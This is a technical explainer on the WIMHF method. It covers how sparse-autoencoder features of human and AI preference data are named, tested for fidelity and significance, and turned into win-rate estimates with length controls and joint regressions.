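The first phrase works best. The second is too narrow to cover two of the pairs. The third fits the outfit pair but picks the wrong response in pairs 3 and 4. The first two pairs alone are not enough to distinguish the three phrases.

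Testing five candidate names for each of 32 features on 300 pairs takes 48,000 of these judgments per dataset. The HypotheSAEs guide puts the cost of 40,000 GPT-5-mini judgments of restaurant reviews at $3.50, so the test is cheap even though preference pairs are longer than reviews.

The researchers then keep only features whose best phrase has a statistically significant fidelity. They limit false positives with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, so a feature's p-value must be below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016.

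WIMHF's published lists for the seven datasets contain 160 named features out of a possible 224. The number per dataset ranges from 16 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, to 31 on Community Alignment. The average is 22.9, whereas the comparison with principal components gave 19.6, and the paper does not explain the gap. The analysis leaves out the other 64 features. Some may have no single meaning, but a low score can also come from a poor phrase or an unreliable judge, so the omitted features could include a real preference.

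### What a passing score means

With 300 pairs and 32 tests, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. At that correlation, the marks and the activations share about 3 percent of their variance (the correlation squared). At WIMHF's mean fidelity of 0.33, they share about 11 percent.

If all activations were the same size and half of them were positive, the correlation would depend only on how often the judge picks the correct response, picks the wrong one, or marks 0. If the judge also never marked 0, a fidelity of 0.18 would mean picking the correct response 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and a fidelity of 0.33 would mean about 66 percent.

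A phrase can also get a low score because it is too narrow. If a judge marked 10 of the 300 pairs correctly and the other 290 as 0, the correlation would be 0.18, just enough to pass. A phrase that is never wrong but applies to only one active pair in nine would score 0.33. The same score can therefore come from a vague phrase that is often wrong or from an accurate phrase that covers a small part of the feature, which need different corrections. Reporting how many pairs got each mark would distinguish the two cases.

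Passing therefore shows that a phrase has some connection with the feature. Weaker connections can pass in a larger test. With 3,000 pairs instead of 300, a correlation of 0.06 would be enough. The fidelity itself is a better guide to how far to trust a name than the fact that it passed, but WIMHF's lists give each feature's frequency and effect without its fidelity.

The test also leaves out pairs on which the feature is inactive, so it can't detect when a name is too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to sustainability but is named "expresses values". The judge would mark the active pairs correctly, because advice about sustainability expresses values. The name would also fit many pairs about religion or family on which the feature is inactive, but the test doesn't include those pairs.

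The LMArena feature "refuses user's request" shows that a convincing name can still be incomplete. The feature is active on 16 percent of pairs, but when Movva and colleagues had a language model look for explicit refusals, the model found one in either response in only 8.8 percent of pairs. More than four in ten of the pairs on which the feature is active must therefore lack an explicit refusal, at least by that model's standard. They may contain evasions, warnings or partial answers. The researchers confirmed that large values of the feature correspond to refusals of toxic requests, so the name fits strong activations well. It is less informative about weaker activations, which also count in the estimate of how judges react.

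### Choosing and testing on the same pairs

As Movva and colleagues describe the procedure, they use the same annotations to pick the best of the five candidates for each feature and to test whether that candidate is significant. The correction for multiple testing accounts for the 32 features but not for the five candidates tried for each. This makes the scores somewhat too high, since the highest of five noisy scores is partly due to chance.

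When phrases have nothing to do with their features, their correlations over 300 pairs average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.058. The best of five independent candidates averages about 0.07. Choosing the best of five raises the chance that at least one of 32 meaningless features passes from about 5 percent to about 12 percent. Correcting for all 160 candidates would raise the passing correlation from 0.18 to about 0.21.

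This inflation is too small to cast doubt on most of the named features. It matters more for the average scores, which could be too high by up to about 0.06. Features with no describable content would still get a mean fidelity of 0.07, about half the 0.13 for principal components. The true inflation is probably smaller, because the five phrases for a feature tend to be similar, so their scores are correlated. Testing only the winning phrases on 300 new pairs would remove the inflation and require a fifth more judgments.

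### When the name predicts what the feature predicts

A name that fits imperfectly is a problem if readers apply a finding about the feature to the concept in the name. *HypotheSAEs* includes a theorem, Proposition 3.1, that limits how far the two can diverge. Let $Z$ be 1 when a feature is active on a text and 0 otherwise, let $\hat Z$ be 1 when the text contains the named concept, and let $Y$ be an outcome between 0 and 1. Movva, Peng and colleagues measure how well the feature predicts the outcome by its separation,

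$$S(Z) = \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\bigr|,$$

which is the difference between the average outcome with the feature and without it. They define $S(\hat Z)$ for the concept in the same way. The proposition is

$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \le \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\ \Pr[Z=0])}.$$

Precision is the share of texts containing the concept that also activate the feature. Recall is the share of texts activating the feature that also contain the concept. The infidelity term $\delta$ is zero when the texts that contain the named concept are exactly those that activate the feature.

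The proof compares the texts that activate the feature with the texts that contain the concept. If at least 70 percent of each group belongs to the other, their average outcomes can differ by at most 0.3, even if the texts outside the overlap have the most extreme outcomes possible. The same argument limits the difference between the texts that don't activate the feature and those that don't contain the concept. Adding the two limits gives $\delta$.

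Suppose a name has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.7, and the feature is active on 15 percent of texts. The concept then occurs in about 13 percent of them, so the smaller probability in the denominator is 0.85 and

$$\delta = \frac{1-0.7}{0.85} \approx 0.35 .$$

If the feature's separation is 0.19, the proposition's lower bound on the concept's separation is 0.19 − 0.35, which is negative and so guarantees nothing. Precision and recall would both have to exceed about 0.84 to guarantee any separation. On the restaurant reviews, the best of ten candidate phrases had a median F1 of 0.79, so even good names can fall short of that threshold.

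In the worst case, a feature predicts winning while the concept in its name predicts losing. This is possible, though contrived. Suppose that of 1,000 responses, 150 activate the feature, 131 contain the concept, and 105 do both. Of the 150 that activate the feature, 104 win, or 69 percent, compared with half of the other 850. If all 45 responses with the feature but not the concept win, and all 26 with the concept but not the feature lose, then responses containing the concept win only 45 percent of the time, while the rest win 54 percent.

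A milder assumption is that the mismatches are unrelated to the outcome, so winning depends only on whether the feature is active. The concept's separation is then 0.14, about three quarters of the feature's. In practice, the separation depends on whether the responses that a name misses or wrongly includes win about as often as the others in their group. The proposition doesn't show whether they do, but a researcher can test this by having a model look for the named concept in new texts and comparing the outcomes directly.

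Movva, Peng and colleagues tested names for 20 features that predicted star ratings in restaurant reviews. For each feature, they generated ten phrases and compared the best-fitting with the worst-fitting. Together, the best phrases explained 76 percent of the variance in ratings and the worst explained 61 percent. The best phrase predicted ratings better than the worst for 17 of the 20 features. For one feature, the best phrase was about disputes over billing or refunds, and it explained 10 percent of the variance by itself. The worst phrase for that feature was about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a complaint, and it had no significant relationship with ratings, so a reader given only that name would have missed the link between billing disputes and ratings.

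Even the selected phrases can lose information. Replacing the activations of the 20 features with judgments based on their names lowered the explained variance by 6 percentage points on the reviews, but not on the speeches from Congress. Selecting among candidate phrases also made little difference on the speeches, where 14 of 20 phrases were significant predictors without selection and 15 were with it.

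Proposition 3.1 does not apply directly to WIMHF. The proposition treats a feature as on or off, whereas WIMHF's features are signed. WIMHF also reports correlations, which are not enough to calculate precision and recall. Its main estimates of what judges reward use the features' activations, not judgments based on their names. The estimates therefore describe the features, and applying them to the named concepts assumes that the names are accurate.

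### What three researchers checked

Movva and colleagues also asked three machine learning researchers from outside their team to rate 47 of the phrases. These described the ten most predictive features on each of five datasets, except for three features that were not significant when considered together with the others. For each phrase, every rater answered yes or no to whether it was clear enough that they could easily decide if a response contained the concept, and to whether it helped them understand what people prefer and was worth exploring further.

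By the median answer, all 47 phrases were interpretable and 41 were helpful. This is useful evidence that the method doesn't produce gibberish or trivia, though Movva and colleagues call the test a basic "sniff test".

But the questions are about the phrases, not how well the phrases fit the data. "Emphasizes sustainability" would be just as interpretable if the feature really responded to a preachy tone. The raters also saw no phrases for comparison, such as names that had failed the fidelity test or plausible made-up ones. If raters had called those interpretable nearly every time too, a perfect score would mean little. A stronger check would be to show people the pairs and a phrase, ask which response the phrase fits, and compare their answers with the activations. This would also test whether people interpret the phrases the way GPT-5-mini does.

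### How reliable automatic descriptions are

Most research on automatic descriptions concerns SAEs trained on the internal activations of language models. The research group EleutherAI found that explanations written by language models resembled those written by people, and estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, versus about $200,000 with earlier methods. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced five cheaper ways to score explanations. In one, detection, a model reads an explanation and a text and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the text. WIMHF's test is similar, but detection includes texts on which the feature is inactive, so it can show when an explanation is too broad.

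A more demanding test uses near misses. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, had a language model write prompts that fit a feature's description and closely related prompts that do not. If the description is good, the feature should be active on the first group and inactive on the second. On 100 features from the language model Gemma-2-2B, initial descriptions scored 82.1 percent on a combined measure of the two. An AI agent raised this to 91.4 percent by looking at the errors and revising the descriptions for up to ten rounds. These scores are not comparable with WIMHF's correlations, because prompts written for the test are likely to be clearer cases than real preference pairs.

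WIMHF's users could run a similar test. They could write two outfit answers that differ only in their advice about sustainability, embed them, subtract one embedding from the other and check whether the sustainability feature activates. They could then repeat this with two answers that differ only in how preachy they sound. This could show which trait activates the feature even when the two usually occur together in the dataset, which reading more of its pairs may not do.

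The choice of judge also matters. When Liu and colleagues had a second model re-evaluate descriptions of how features affect a language model's output, it agreed with the first model's pass-or-fail decision in 87.1 percent of cases. WIMHF uses a single judge model for its fidelity scores.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, are more sceptical. They used ready-made SAEs for Llama 3.1 and reproduced the basic finding that SAEs yield interpretable features. But they also found unexpected activations, and features with similar themes that were hard to tell apart. Nothing in training limits how much features may overlap, so two features can each have a sensible description even if nobody can state the difference between them.

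The same thing happens in WIMHF's results. On Reddit, one feature is named "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" and another "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations". Despite the similar names, WIMHF estimates that, with length held constant, a comment's chance of being preferred is 29 percentage points higher with the first feature and 10 points lower with the second. The features must differ in some way that matters to Reddit users and that neither name captures. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that short descriptions are incomplete, and recommend reading pairs with a range of activations before relying on a name.

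## Estimating how strongly each feature is rewarded

For each named feature, WIMHF fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from the feature's activation and the difference in length between the two responses:

$$\Pr(y=1)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta).$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the judge chose response A, $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the number of words in A minus the number in B. Movva and colleagues rescale both predictors to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so $\beta_j$ corresponds to a rise of one standard deviation in the activation, and $\gamma$ to the same rise in the length difference. The intercept $\alpha$ would pick up any advantage A has regardless of content, but random swapping keeps it close to zero. Each named feature gets its own regression, which makes 31 for Community Alignment. The coefficients describe associations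 in the labels, which need not be causal.

In the outfit pair, let A be the tuxedo answer, whose sustainability activation was −0.52 earlier. Movva and colleagues report an average coefficient of −0.28 across annotators for sustainability in Community Alignment. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 0.2, $\gamma$ is 0.3, and the tuxedo answer is half a standard deviation shorter than the other answer. The standardised activation is −2.6, and the sum inside the sigmoid is (−0.28)(−2.6) + (0.3)(−0.5) = 0.58. The tuxedo answer then wins with a probability of 64 percent. If the two answers were equally long, the probability would be 67 percent.

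### From a coefficient to a win-rate change

An increase of one standard deviation in a feature multiplies the odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) by $e^{\beta_j}$, where $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient. A coefficient of 0.4 gives a factor of 1.49, which turns even odds into about 3 to 2, or a 60 percent chance of winning. The paper mistakenly says that this factor multiplies the log-odds. Even odds have log-odds of zero, and multiplying that by 1.49 would change nothing. The same coefficient adds fewer percentage points when the odds are lopsided. For example, it would raise a 73 percent chance only to 80 percent.

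Percentage points are easier to read than odds, so WIMHF also reports a win-rate change for each feature. The size of this change depends on the feature's starting value. Suppose a feature is +1 when response A shows it more, −1 when response B does and 0 when neither does, and that its coefficient is 0.4 with no other effects. A then wins about 60 percent of the time at +1, 50 percent at 0 and 40 percent at −1. Moving from 0 to +1 adds about 10 points to A's win rate, while moving from −1 to +1 adds about 20.

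Movva and colleagues' wording allows both readings. One table caption describes the change "when a response contains the feature", and another compares positive with negative values. Their formula settles it. They drop the pairs on which the feature is inactive, replace the activation with a variable $D$ that is 1 if the activation is positive and 0 if it is negative, and refit the regression. The win-rate change is the average over pairs of

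$$\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta)-\sigma(\alpha+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta).$$

$D=0$ means that response B shows the feature, not that the feature is absent. In the example, this regression would give an intercept of −0.4 and a coefficient of 0.8, so the change is $\sigma(0.4)-\sigma(-0.4)$, or 20 points.

The published numbers are consistent with this. For some features of Community Alignment, the paper gives the coefficient $\beta_j$, the share $p$ of pairs on which the feature is active, and the win-rate change. If a feature's nonzero activations all have the same size, that size is $1/\sqrt{p}$ standard deviations, so the log-odds on an active pair are $\beta_j/\sqrt{p}$ in favour of A or B. This gives a rough prediction for each reading.

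| Feature | Coefficient | Active on | Predicted, absent to A | Predicted, B to A | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 24% | +19 | +38 | +36 |
| No economic or financial framing | 0.07 | 7% | +7 | +13 | +14 |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections | −0.26 | 27% | −12 | −25 | −25 |
| Sustainability | −0.28 | 13% | −18 | −37 | −34 |
| Prose instead of lists | −0.37 | 16% | −22 | −43 | −48 |

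The "B to A" predictions are close to the published values in all five rows, and the others are about half the published size. So the −34 for sustainability means that when two equally long responses differ on it, the one that emphasises it wins about 33 percent of the time and the other about 67 percent. It doesn't mean that adding sustainability to a response lowers its chance of winning from 50 percent to 16 percent.

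Coefficients and win-rate changes can rank features differently. In the table, the coefficient for cultural reflections is nearly four times the one for avoiding economic framing, but its win-rate change is less than twice as large. A standardised coefficient is larger for features that occur often, so it measures how much a feature contributes to predictions over the whole dataset, while the win-rate change measures how judges react when the feature occurs. Sorting by win-rate change is therefore better for finding strong reactions to rare content, although this measure treats weak and strong activations the same.

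### Why length is in the equation

Judges in many datasets tend to pick longer responses, and many features are correlated with length. Suppose the longer response wins 65 percent of the time, and judges don't care whether a response gives examples. If the response with examples is also the longer one in 90 percent of pairs, it wins 0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 35 = 62 percent of the time. A regression that omits length would attribute a win-rate change of +24 points (62 − 38) to giving examples. Including length reduces the estimate to zero.

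Movva and colleagues treat the length control as optional and write that "length-like" features emerge as expressed preferences without it. The appendix they cite for this reports checks with another embedding model and another random seed, but no regressions without the length control. It is therefore unclear how much the control changes their results.

Controlling for length also changes what some feature names mean. On LMArena, the estimate for "gives terse responses" is +5 points. This estimate holds word count fixed, so it isn't evidence that voters like short answers. It may instead reflect a clipped style or some other trait that the name doesn't describe.

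Controlling for length can remove part of the effect a developer wants to measure. Giving examples makes a response longer, and judges may like the extra length because it contains examples. To predict how a response would fare with examples added, a developer needs the total difference, including the effect of the added words, from a regression without the length control. The controlled estimate is useful for deciding whether examples are a better use of 50 words than something else. Running both regressions takes very little extra work.

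The equation also assumes that every extra word has the same effect on the log-odds, and that $\gamma$ is the same for all judges. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. It found that length carried more weight in people's ratings than any other feature, but that the weight varied from person to person. Participants who more often asked for shorter responses in their other conversations gave length less weight. The priorities participants stated in a survey did not detectably predict how much weight they gave it. When WIMHF fits one $\gamma$ to all judges, some of the effect of length on particular judges' ratings can end up in the coefficients of features that correlate with length.

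### When features overlap

Features can be correlated with each other as well as with length. In an invented set of 1,000 pairs, each pair has one formatted and one plain response of equal length.

| The formatted response has | Pairs | Pairs it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Lists and headings | 800 | 480 |
| Lists only | 100 | 60 |
| Headings only | 100 | 50 |

These judges reward lists but not headings. Responses with lists win 540 of 900 pairs, or 60 percent, so a regression on lists alone gives a win-rate change of +20 points. Responses with headings win 530 of 900, and a regression on headings alone gives +18. But a regression on both features together gives lists a coefficient of 0.41 and headings a coefficient of 0.

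Both results for headings are correct. The +18 reflects whether responses with headings tend to win, which is relevant when checking what a model could pick up from the labels. For working out what the judges liked, the relevant result is the 0, because it shows whether headings still help once lists are taken into account.

WIMHF's published win-rate changes come from regressions on one feature at a time, and Movva and colleagues follow up with joint regressions. On LMArena, for example, responses that avoid sexual content tend to lose, and so do refusals. Since a refusal also avoids sexual content, the penalty for refusals could have explained why responses that avoid sexual content lose. But these responses still tended to lose when the researchers controlled for the refusal feature.

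A joint regression needs pairs in which the overlapping features do not vary together. In the table, only 200 of the 1,000 pairs help distinguish the effect of lists from that of headings. With only 10 such pairs, the regression would still show that formatting is rewarded, but its split of the effect between the two features would be almost random. Sharma and colleagues had this problem in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), where they regressed 15,000 human choices on 24 features. The estimated effects of two features, explicit and implicit agreement with the user, had a clear negative correlation, so if one estimate was too high, the other was probably too low. The researchers warn that the individual effects of these two features "may be unreliable". The estimate of their combined effect is more reliable.

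Joint coefficients also depend on which other features are in the regression. If a larger SAE splits "lists" into "numbered lists" and "bulleted lists", the joint coefficient for each is estimated with the other held fixed. The coefficient from a single-feature regression does not change when more features are added to the analysis.

To select its features, HypotheSAEs uses the Lasso, a joint regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. For an outcome on a numerical scale, Movva, Peng and colleagues minimise

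$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert \mathbf{y}-Z\boldsymbol\beta\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\boldsymbol\beta\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the average squared prediction error over $N$ texts, and the second is $\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. For a choice between two options, a logistic loss replaces the squared error. With squared error and standardised, uncorrelated features, the penalty moves each coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/2$, stopping at zero. With $\lambda=0.1$, coefficients of 0.12, 0.07 and 0.03 become 0.07, 0.02 and 0. HypotheSAEs adjusts $\lambda$ until exactly the desired number of features, such as 20, have nonzero coefficients.

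The Lasso finds a short list of features that predicts the outcome well. In the formatting example, it would tend to keep lists and drop headings. When two features are near-duplicates, small accidents in the data decide which one it keeps, so a dropped feature may still predict the outcome well by itself. The penalty also shrinks the remaining coefficients, making them too small to serve as effect sizes. HypotheSAEs therefore tests the named concepts again on held-out texts. According to the software guide by Movva, Peng and colleagues, its output lists both a one-at-a-time difference and a joint coefficient for each concept, so users can see where the two are inconsistent.

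Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, tried Lasso selection on preference pairs labelled by AI judges. They trained an SAE with 128 features, used the Lasso to pick the 32 that best predicted each judge's choices, and compared these with the features of an ordinary 32-feature SAE. The ordinary SAE was the better choice for describing preference data, because Lasso selection raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02 and reduced the number of features with reliable descriptions from 18 to between 7 and 17, depending on the judge.

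### Effects that depend on the context

A single coefficient averages over every prompt in the dataset, which can be misleading if, for example, judges like jokes in answers to casual prompts but dislike them in answers to serious ones.

| Prompts | Pairs with one joking response | Joking response wins | Win-rate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 1,000 | 650 | +30 |
| Serious | 1,000 | 350 | −30 |
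| All | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The pooled regression estimates no effect for jokes, although judges react strongly to them in both settings. If only 100 of the 2,000 prompts were serious, the pooled estimate would be +27 points, which would hide the judges' dislike of jokes in serious answers.

The remedy is an interaction term. Let $c$ be 1 for serious prompts and 0 for casual ones, and fit

$$\Pr(y=1)=\sigma\bigl(\alpha+(\beta+\delta c)\,z+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta\bigr).$$

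In this example, the coefficient for casual prompts is $\beta = 0.62$, and the coefficient for serious prompts differs from it by $\delta = -1.24$. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether including $\delta$ improves the model's fit more than chance would. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes the observed choices. Here it is 183, and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5 percent level. Movva and colleagues use the same kind of test to find features whose coefficients differ between groups of annotators, such as those with different politics or from different countries.

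*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) extends the idea to feature selection. It builds on HypotheSAEs and lets the researcher specify covariates, which are background variables, such as topic or period, whose values divide the data into strata. One of its two methods, interaction-lasso, adds the product of every feature and every covariate to the Lasso, so it can select a feature that matters only in one stratum. The other subtracts each stratum's average from the activations and outcomes, then gives more weight to texts from small strata.

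They tested both methods on summaries of bills from the US Congress, arranged into two collections with known differences. When the topics of interest were scarcest in one collection, the subtract-and-reweight method recovered the differences with an F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary Lasso and 0.21 for interaction-lasso. When the differences reversed direction between two periods, only interaction-lasso recovered them. Reweighting can't help with a reversal because, in the jokes example with 100 serious prompts, weighting the two strata equally would turn the misleading +27 back into 0, which is also misleading.

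Part of Xu and colleagues' remedy is unnecessary for preference pairs, which they did not study. Subtracting stratum averages removes misleading correlations, such as one they cite from earlier research, in which talk of national parks predicts a politician's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states. In a preference pair, the same judge compares two responses to the same prompt. After random swapping, A wins about half the time in every stratum and the average activation is close to zero, so subtracting the averages changes very little. Small strata and reversals are still a problem.

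Interaction terms need a lot of data. If a feature is active on 13 percent of pairs and 5 percent of prompts are medical, only about 65 pairs in 10,000 show how judges react to the feature in medical answers. Testing 32 features against five covariates also requires 160 tests. It makes sense to test only covariates for which a reversal is plausible and would matter.

### Comparing two judges on the same features

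WIMHF's features don't depend on the labels, so a researcher can regress two sets of labels on the same features. If people and an AI model have judged the same prompts and responses, any difference between a feature's two coefficients comes from the judges. Lasso selection would spoil this comparison because it would pick a different list of features for each judge.

Wedgwood and colleagues made such a comparison with 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM. They trained one SAE with WIMHF's settings, collected choices from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and estimated a win-rate change for each feature and judge. All three models favoured responses about concrete structures and measurable processes over responses that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, whereas people slightly preferred the latter. On a feature for fulfilling harmful requests instead of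 refusing, the win-rate changes were about six points lower for GPT-5.1 and Claude than for people. Wedgwood and colleagues describe their estimates as holding the other features constant, while WIMHF holds only length constant, so the two papers' figures are not interchangeable.

To test a difference, a researcher can enter every pair twice, once with each label, and let $s$ be 0 for the human label and 1 for the AI label:

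$$\Pr(y=1)=\sigma\bigl(\alpha+\beta z+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta+s\,(\alpha'+\delta z+\gamma'\ell_\Delta)\bigr).$$

The test is whether $\delta$ differs from zero. The model needs $\gamma'$ because an AI judge may reward length more or less than people do, and without this term the estimate of $\delta$ could include that difference.

The human and AI labels on a pair are not independent, so the analysis should account for their correlation. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 pairs. Both judges pick the response with the feature in 450 of them, only the human does in 100, only the AI does in 200, and neither does in 250. The judges agree on 70 percent of pairs, roughly the rate that Wedgwood and colleagues report for people and AI models. The human picks the response with the feature 55 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent, which are win-rate changes of +10 and +30 points. Treating the labels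 as separate samples gives the 10-point difference between 55 and 65 percent a standard error of 2.2 points. Accounting for the correlation lowers it to 1.7. With real data, the researcher can resample whole pairs, keeping both labels together, and refit the regression each time.

Wedgwood and colleagues also compared GPT-5.1 with Reddit users on questions about academia and law, and report agreement of only about 30 percent. This is strange because two judges choosing at random would agree half the time. GPT-5.1 may really favour the comments that Reddit users reject, or one set of labels may have been reversed. If the labels were reversed, the true agreement would be about 70 percent, the same as on the other data, and every win-rate change for one of the judges would have the wrong sign. The labels need to be checked before anyone relies on the large differences reported for Reddit.

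Even with correct labels, one judge's win-rate changes can be smaller than another's just because that judge chose more carelessly. Suppose people and an AI judge have the same tastes, and a feature would change the win rate by +30 points for both, but people choose at random in one comparison out of five. Their measured change falls to +24, and the six-point gap looks like a difference in tastes. Carelessness shrinks all of a judge's win-rate changes towards zero by about the same proportion, so a researcher can look for that pattern across the whole list of features. It can't reverse the sign of a preference, so the opposite signs on concreteness are better evidence of a real disagreement than a gap of a few points between two estimates with the same sign.

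## False discoveries and how to catch them

A finding that judges penalise sustainability can be wrong in four ways. The association may be due to chance in the sample. It may be real but belong to a trait that the feature's name misses, such as a preachy tone. The name may be right, but the judges may have penalised something that often accompanies sustainability, such as irrelevance. Or the feature may be a product of one training run, and a second run on the same pairs would not find it. A check that catches one of these errors can easily miss the others.

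### Features that predict by chance

At the usual 5 percent threshold, 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 of 32 irrelevant features pass on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{32}\approx 0.81 .$$

The Bonferroni threshold of 0.0016, which WIMHF also uses for feature names, lowers the chance of any false pass to just under 5 percent. The chance stays below 5 percent even when features are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities.

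Movva and colleagues test which features predict the labels, using a significance threshold of 5 percent divided by the number of named features in the dataset. Across the seven datasets, 98 of 160 named features pass. With this correction, chance produces at most 0.05 false passes per dataset on average, or 0.35 across all seven, so it can explain very little of the published list.

That calculation treats every pair as independent evidence. Community Alignment has about 65 comparisons per annotator, so one annotator with unusual tastes can skew many pairs in the same direction. Resampling whole annotators instead of single pairs gives error estimates that account for this correlation.

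Another check is to replace every label with a coin flip and rerun the regressions. Any feature that passes is then a false discovery. This doesn't require retraining the SAE, so a thousand reruns take little compute.

Bonferroni becomes strict when there are thousands of features, and some researchers accept a few errors to get more findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the p-values and compares the $i$-th smallest with 0.05 × $i$/32, so the threshold for the tenth smallest is 0.016 instead of Bonferroni's 0.0016. It then reports everything up to the largest $i$ that passes. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) tests around 10,000 concepts and limits the chance of $k$ or more false findings, for a $k$ the researcher chooses. Bonferroni is a reasonable choice when there are only 32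 features and a developer may act on any one of them.

### Significant but too small to matter

In a large dataset, even very small effects can be statistically significant. Suppose a feature is active on $n$ pairs, and the response that shows it wins a share $s$ of them. The win-rate change is then $2s-1$, and its standard error is about $100/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points when $s$ is near one half. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5 percent level, and at least 3.16 to pass the corrected threshold for 32 tests.

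| Pairs on which the feature is active | Smallest change that passes at 5 percent | Smallest change that passes after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 points | 32 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 3 points |
| 100,000 | 0.6 points | 1 point |

On Community Alignment, 29 of the 31 named features are significant. Six of the 31 have a win-rate change of 3 points or less in either direction, so at least four of those six are significant. One of the six is "doesn't discuss food or cooking", at +3, so the response with this feature wins 51.5 percent of the time. A list of significant features would include it alongside the 48-point penalty for writing prose instead of lists.

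Such small effects also stay small in training. A win rate of 51.5 percent corresponds to a difference of 0.06 in reward score. In the idealised version of training described earlier, with $\beta = 3$, that difference raises the share of responses with a trait from 20 percent to only 23 percent.

A developer can decide on the smallest change worth acting on before looking at the results. For example, a minimum of 10 points leaves 14 of the 31 features. A feature that fails the test may still matter to the judges. If it is active on only 2 percent of 10,000 pairs, it has 200 active pairs, and a real change of 20 points could easily fail. A confidence interval helps the developer avoid both acting on a trivial change and dismissing a real one, because it shows whether a change is small or just imprecisely estimated.

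### Held-out pairs and tests of the name

An analyst's correction for multiple testing covers only the tests they count. Someone who tries several SAE sizes, looks at subgroups of annotators and then reports the most striking result has run far more than 32 tests. Choosing the most striking result also makes its estimated effect too large. If none of 32 features matters and each is active on 1,000 pairs, the largest of the 32 estimates will typically be about 7 points from zero by chance.

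The remedy is to choose findings on one part of the data and estimate them on another. On new pairs, the estimate for that meaningless feature would be centred on zero. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses this kind of split to find shortcuts in text classifiers. A pattern must be associated with a label in both a discovery set and a separate validation set.

HypotheSAEs needs held-out data because it uses the outcome to select its features. WIMHF does not use the outcome to select features, so it can validly test all of them on the same pairs. Testing on the same pairs is no longer valid once someone uses the labels to decide what to examine, for example by picking the most surprising preference and searching for the country where it is strongest.

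Held-out data can also show that a feature has the wrong name. In HypotheSAEs, a language model reads each held-out text and marks whether it contains the named concept. The final test uses these marks instead of the SAE's activations, so its result applies to the phrase that people will read. Movva and colleagues used a similar method to compare datasets. They wrote 12 general descriptions, had GPT-5-mini mark which response fitted each description better in 10,000 random pairs per dataset, and estimated win-rate changes from the marks.

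In an invented example, the sustainability feature is misnamed and really tracks a preachy tone. It is active on 1,000 pairs, and the preachy response wins 330 of them, a change of −34 points. Only 600 of the preachy responses mention sustainability, and they lose as often as the rest. In another 400 pairs, one response mentions sustainability without preaching, and it wins half the time. A regression on the marks covers the 600 and the 400, and gives a change of about −20 points. That penalty is still large, so a researcher who looks only at the total might accept the name. The 400 pairs that fit the name without activating the feature are better evidence that the name is wrong, because their change is zero.

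Feature names can be wrong in this way because of how SAEs learn. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, analyse feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for words that start with "s" may fail to activate on "short" because another feature already covers that word. This happens because SAEs limit how many features can be active at once. Representing "short" with one combined feature instead of two leaves room for another, so training favours the combined feature, and the general feature is left with exceptions that its name doesn't mention.

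A small SAE can also merge traits. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found a feature in an SAE with 4,096 features that was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. In an SAE with 131,072 features, each had its own feature. WIMHF uses only 32 features, so it is much more likely to merge traits that often occur together, such as sustainability and preachiness. If it does, neither name quite fits the merged feature. Writing better names won't fix this, but a larger SAE might separate the two traits.

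### The sustainability penalty

Even a correctly named feature with a reliable effect estimate doesn't show what the judges valued. The clearest example in WIMHF is the win-rate change of −34 points for sustainability in Community Alignment.

Movva and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the annotators disliked environmentalism. About 75 percent of the annotators identify as centre or left-leaning, and the environmental advice in the printed examples seems irrelevant. The figure on politics is weak evidence, because people in the centre may not care much about the environment. The examples are more persuasive, but there are only three, and the one about remote work doesn't fit the pattern.

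The other Community Alignment features also support the irrelevance explanation. The dataset's responses come from a model told to write four answers with diverse values, so a plain request often gets an answer built around a theme. Judges tend to reject these themes. Responses gain 20 points by not emphasising community ties, 19 by not emphasising technological solutions and 14 by avoiding an economic framing. An annotator who wanted outfits would have had reason to reject any of these themes.

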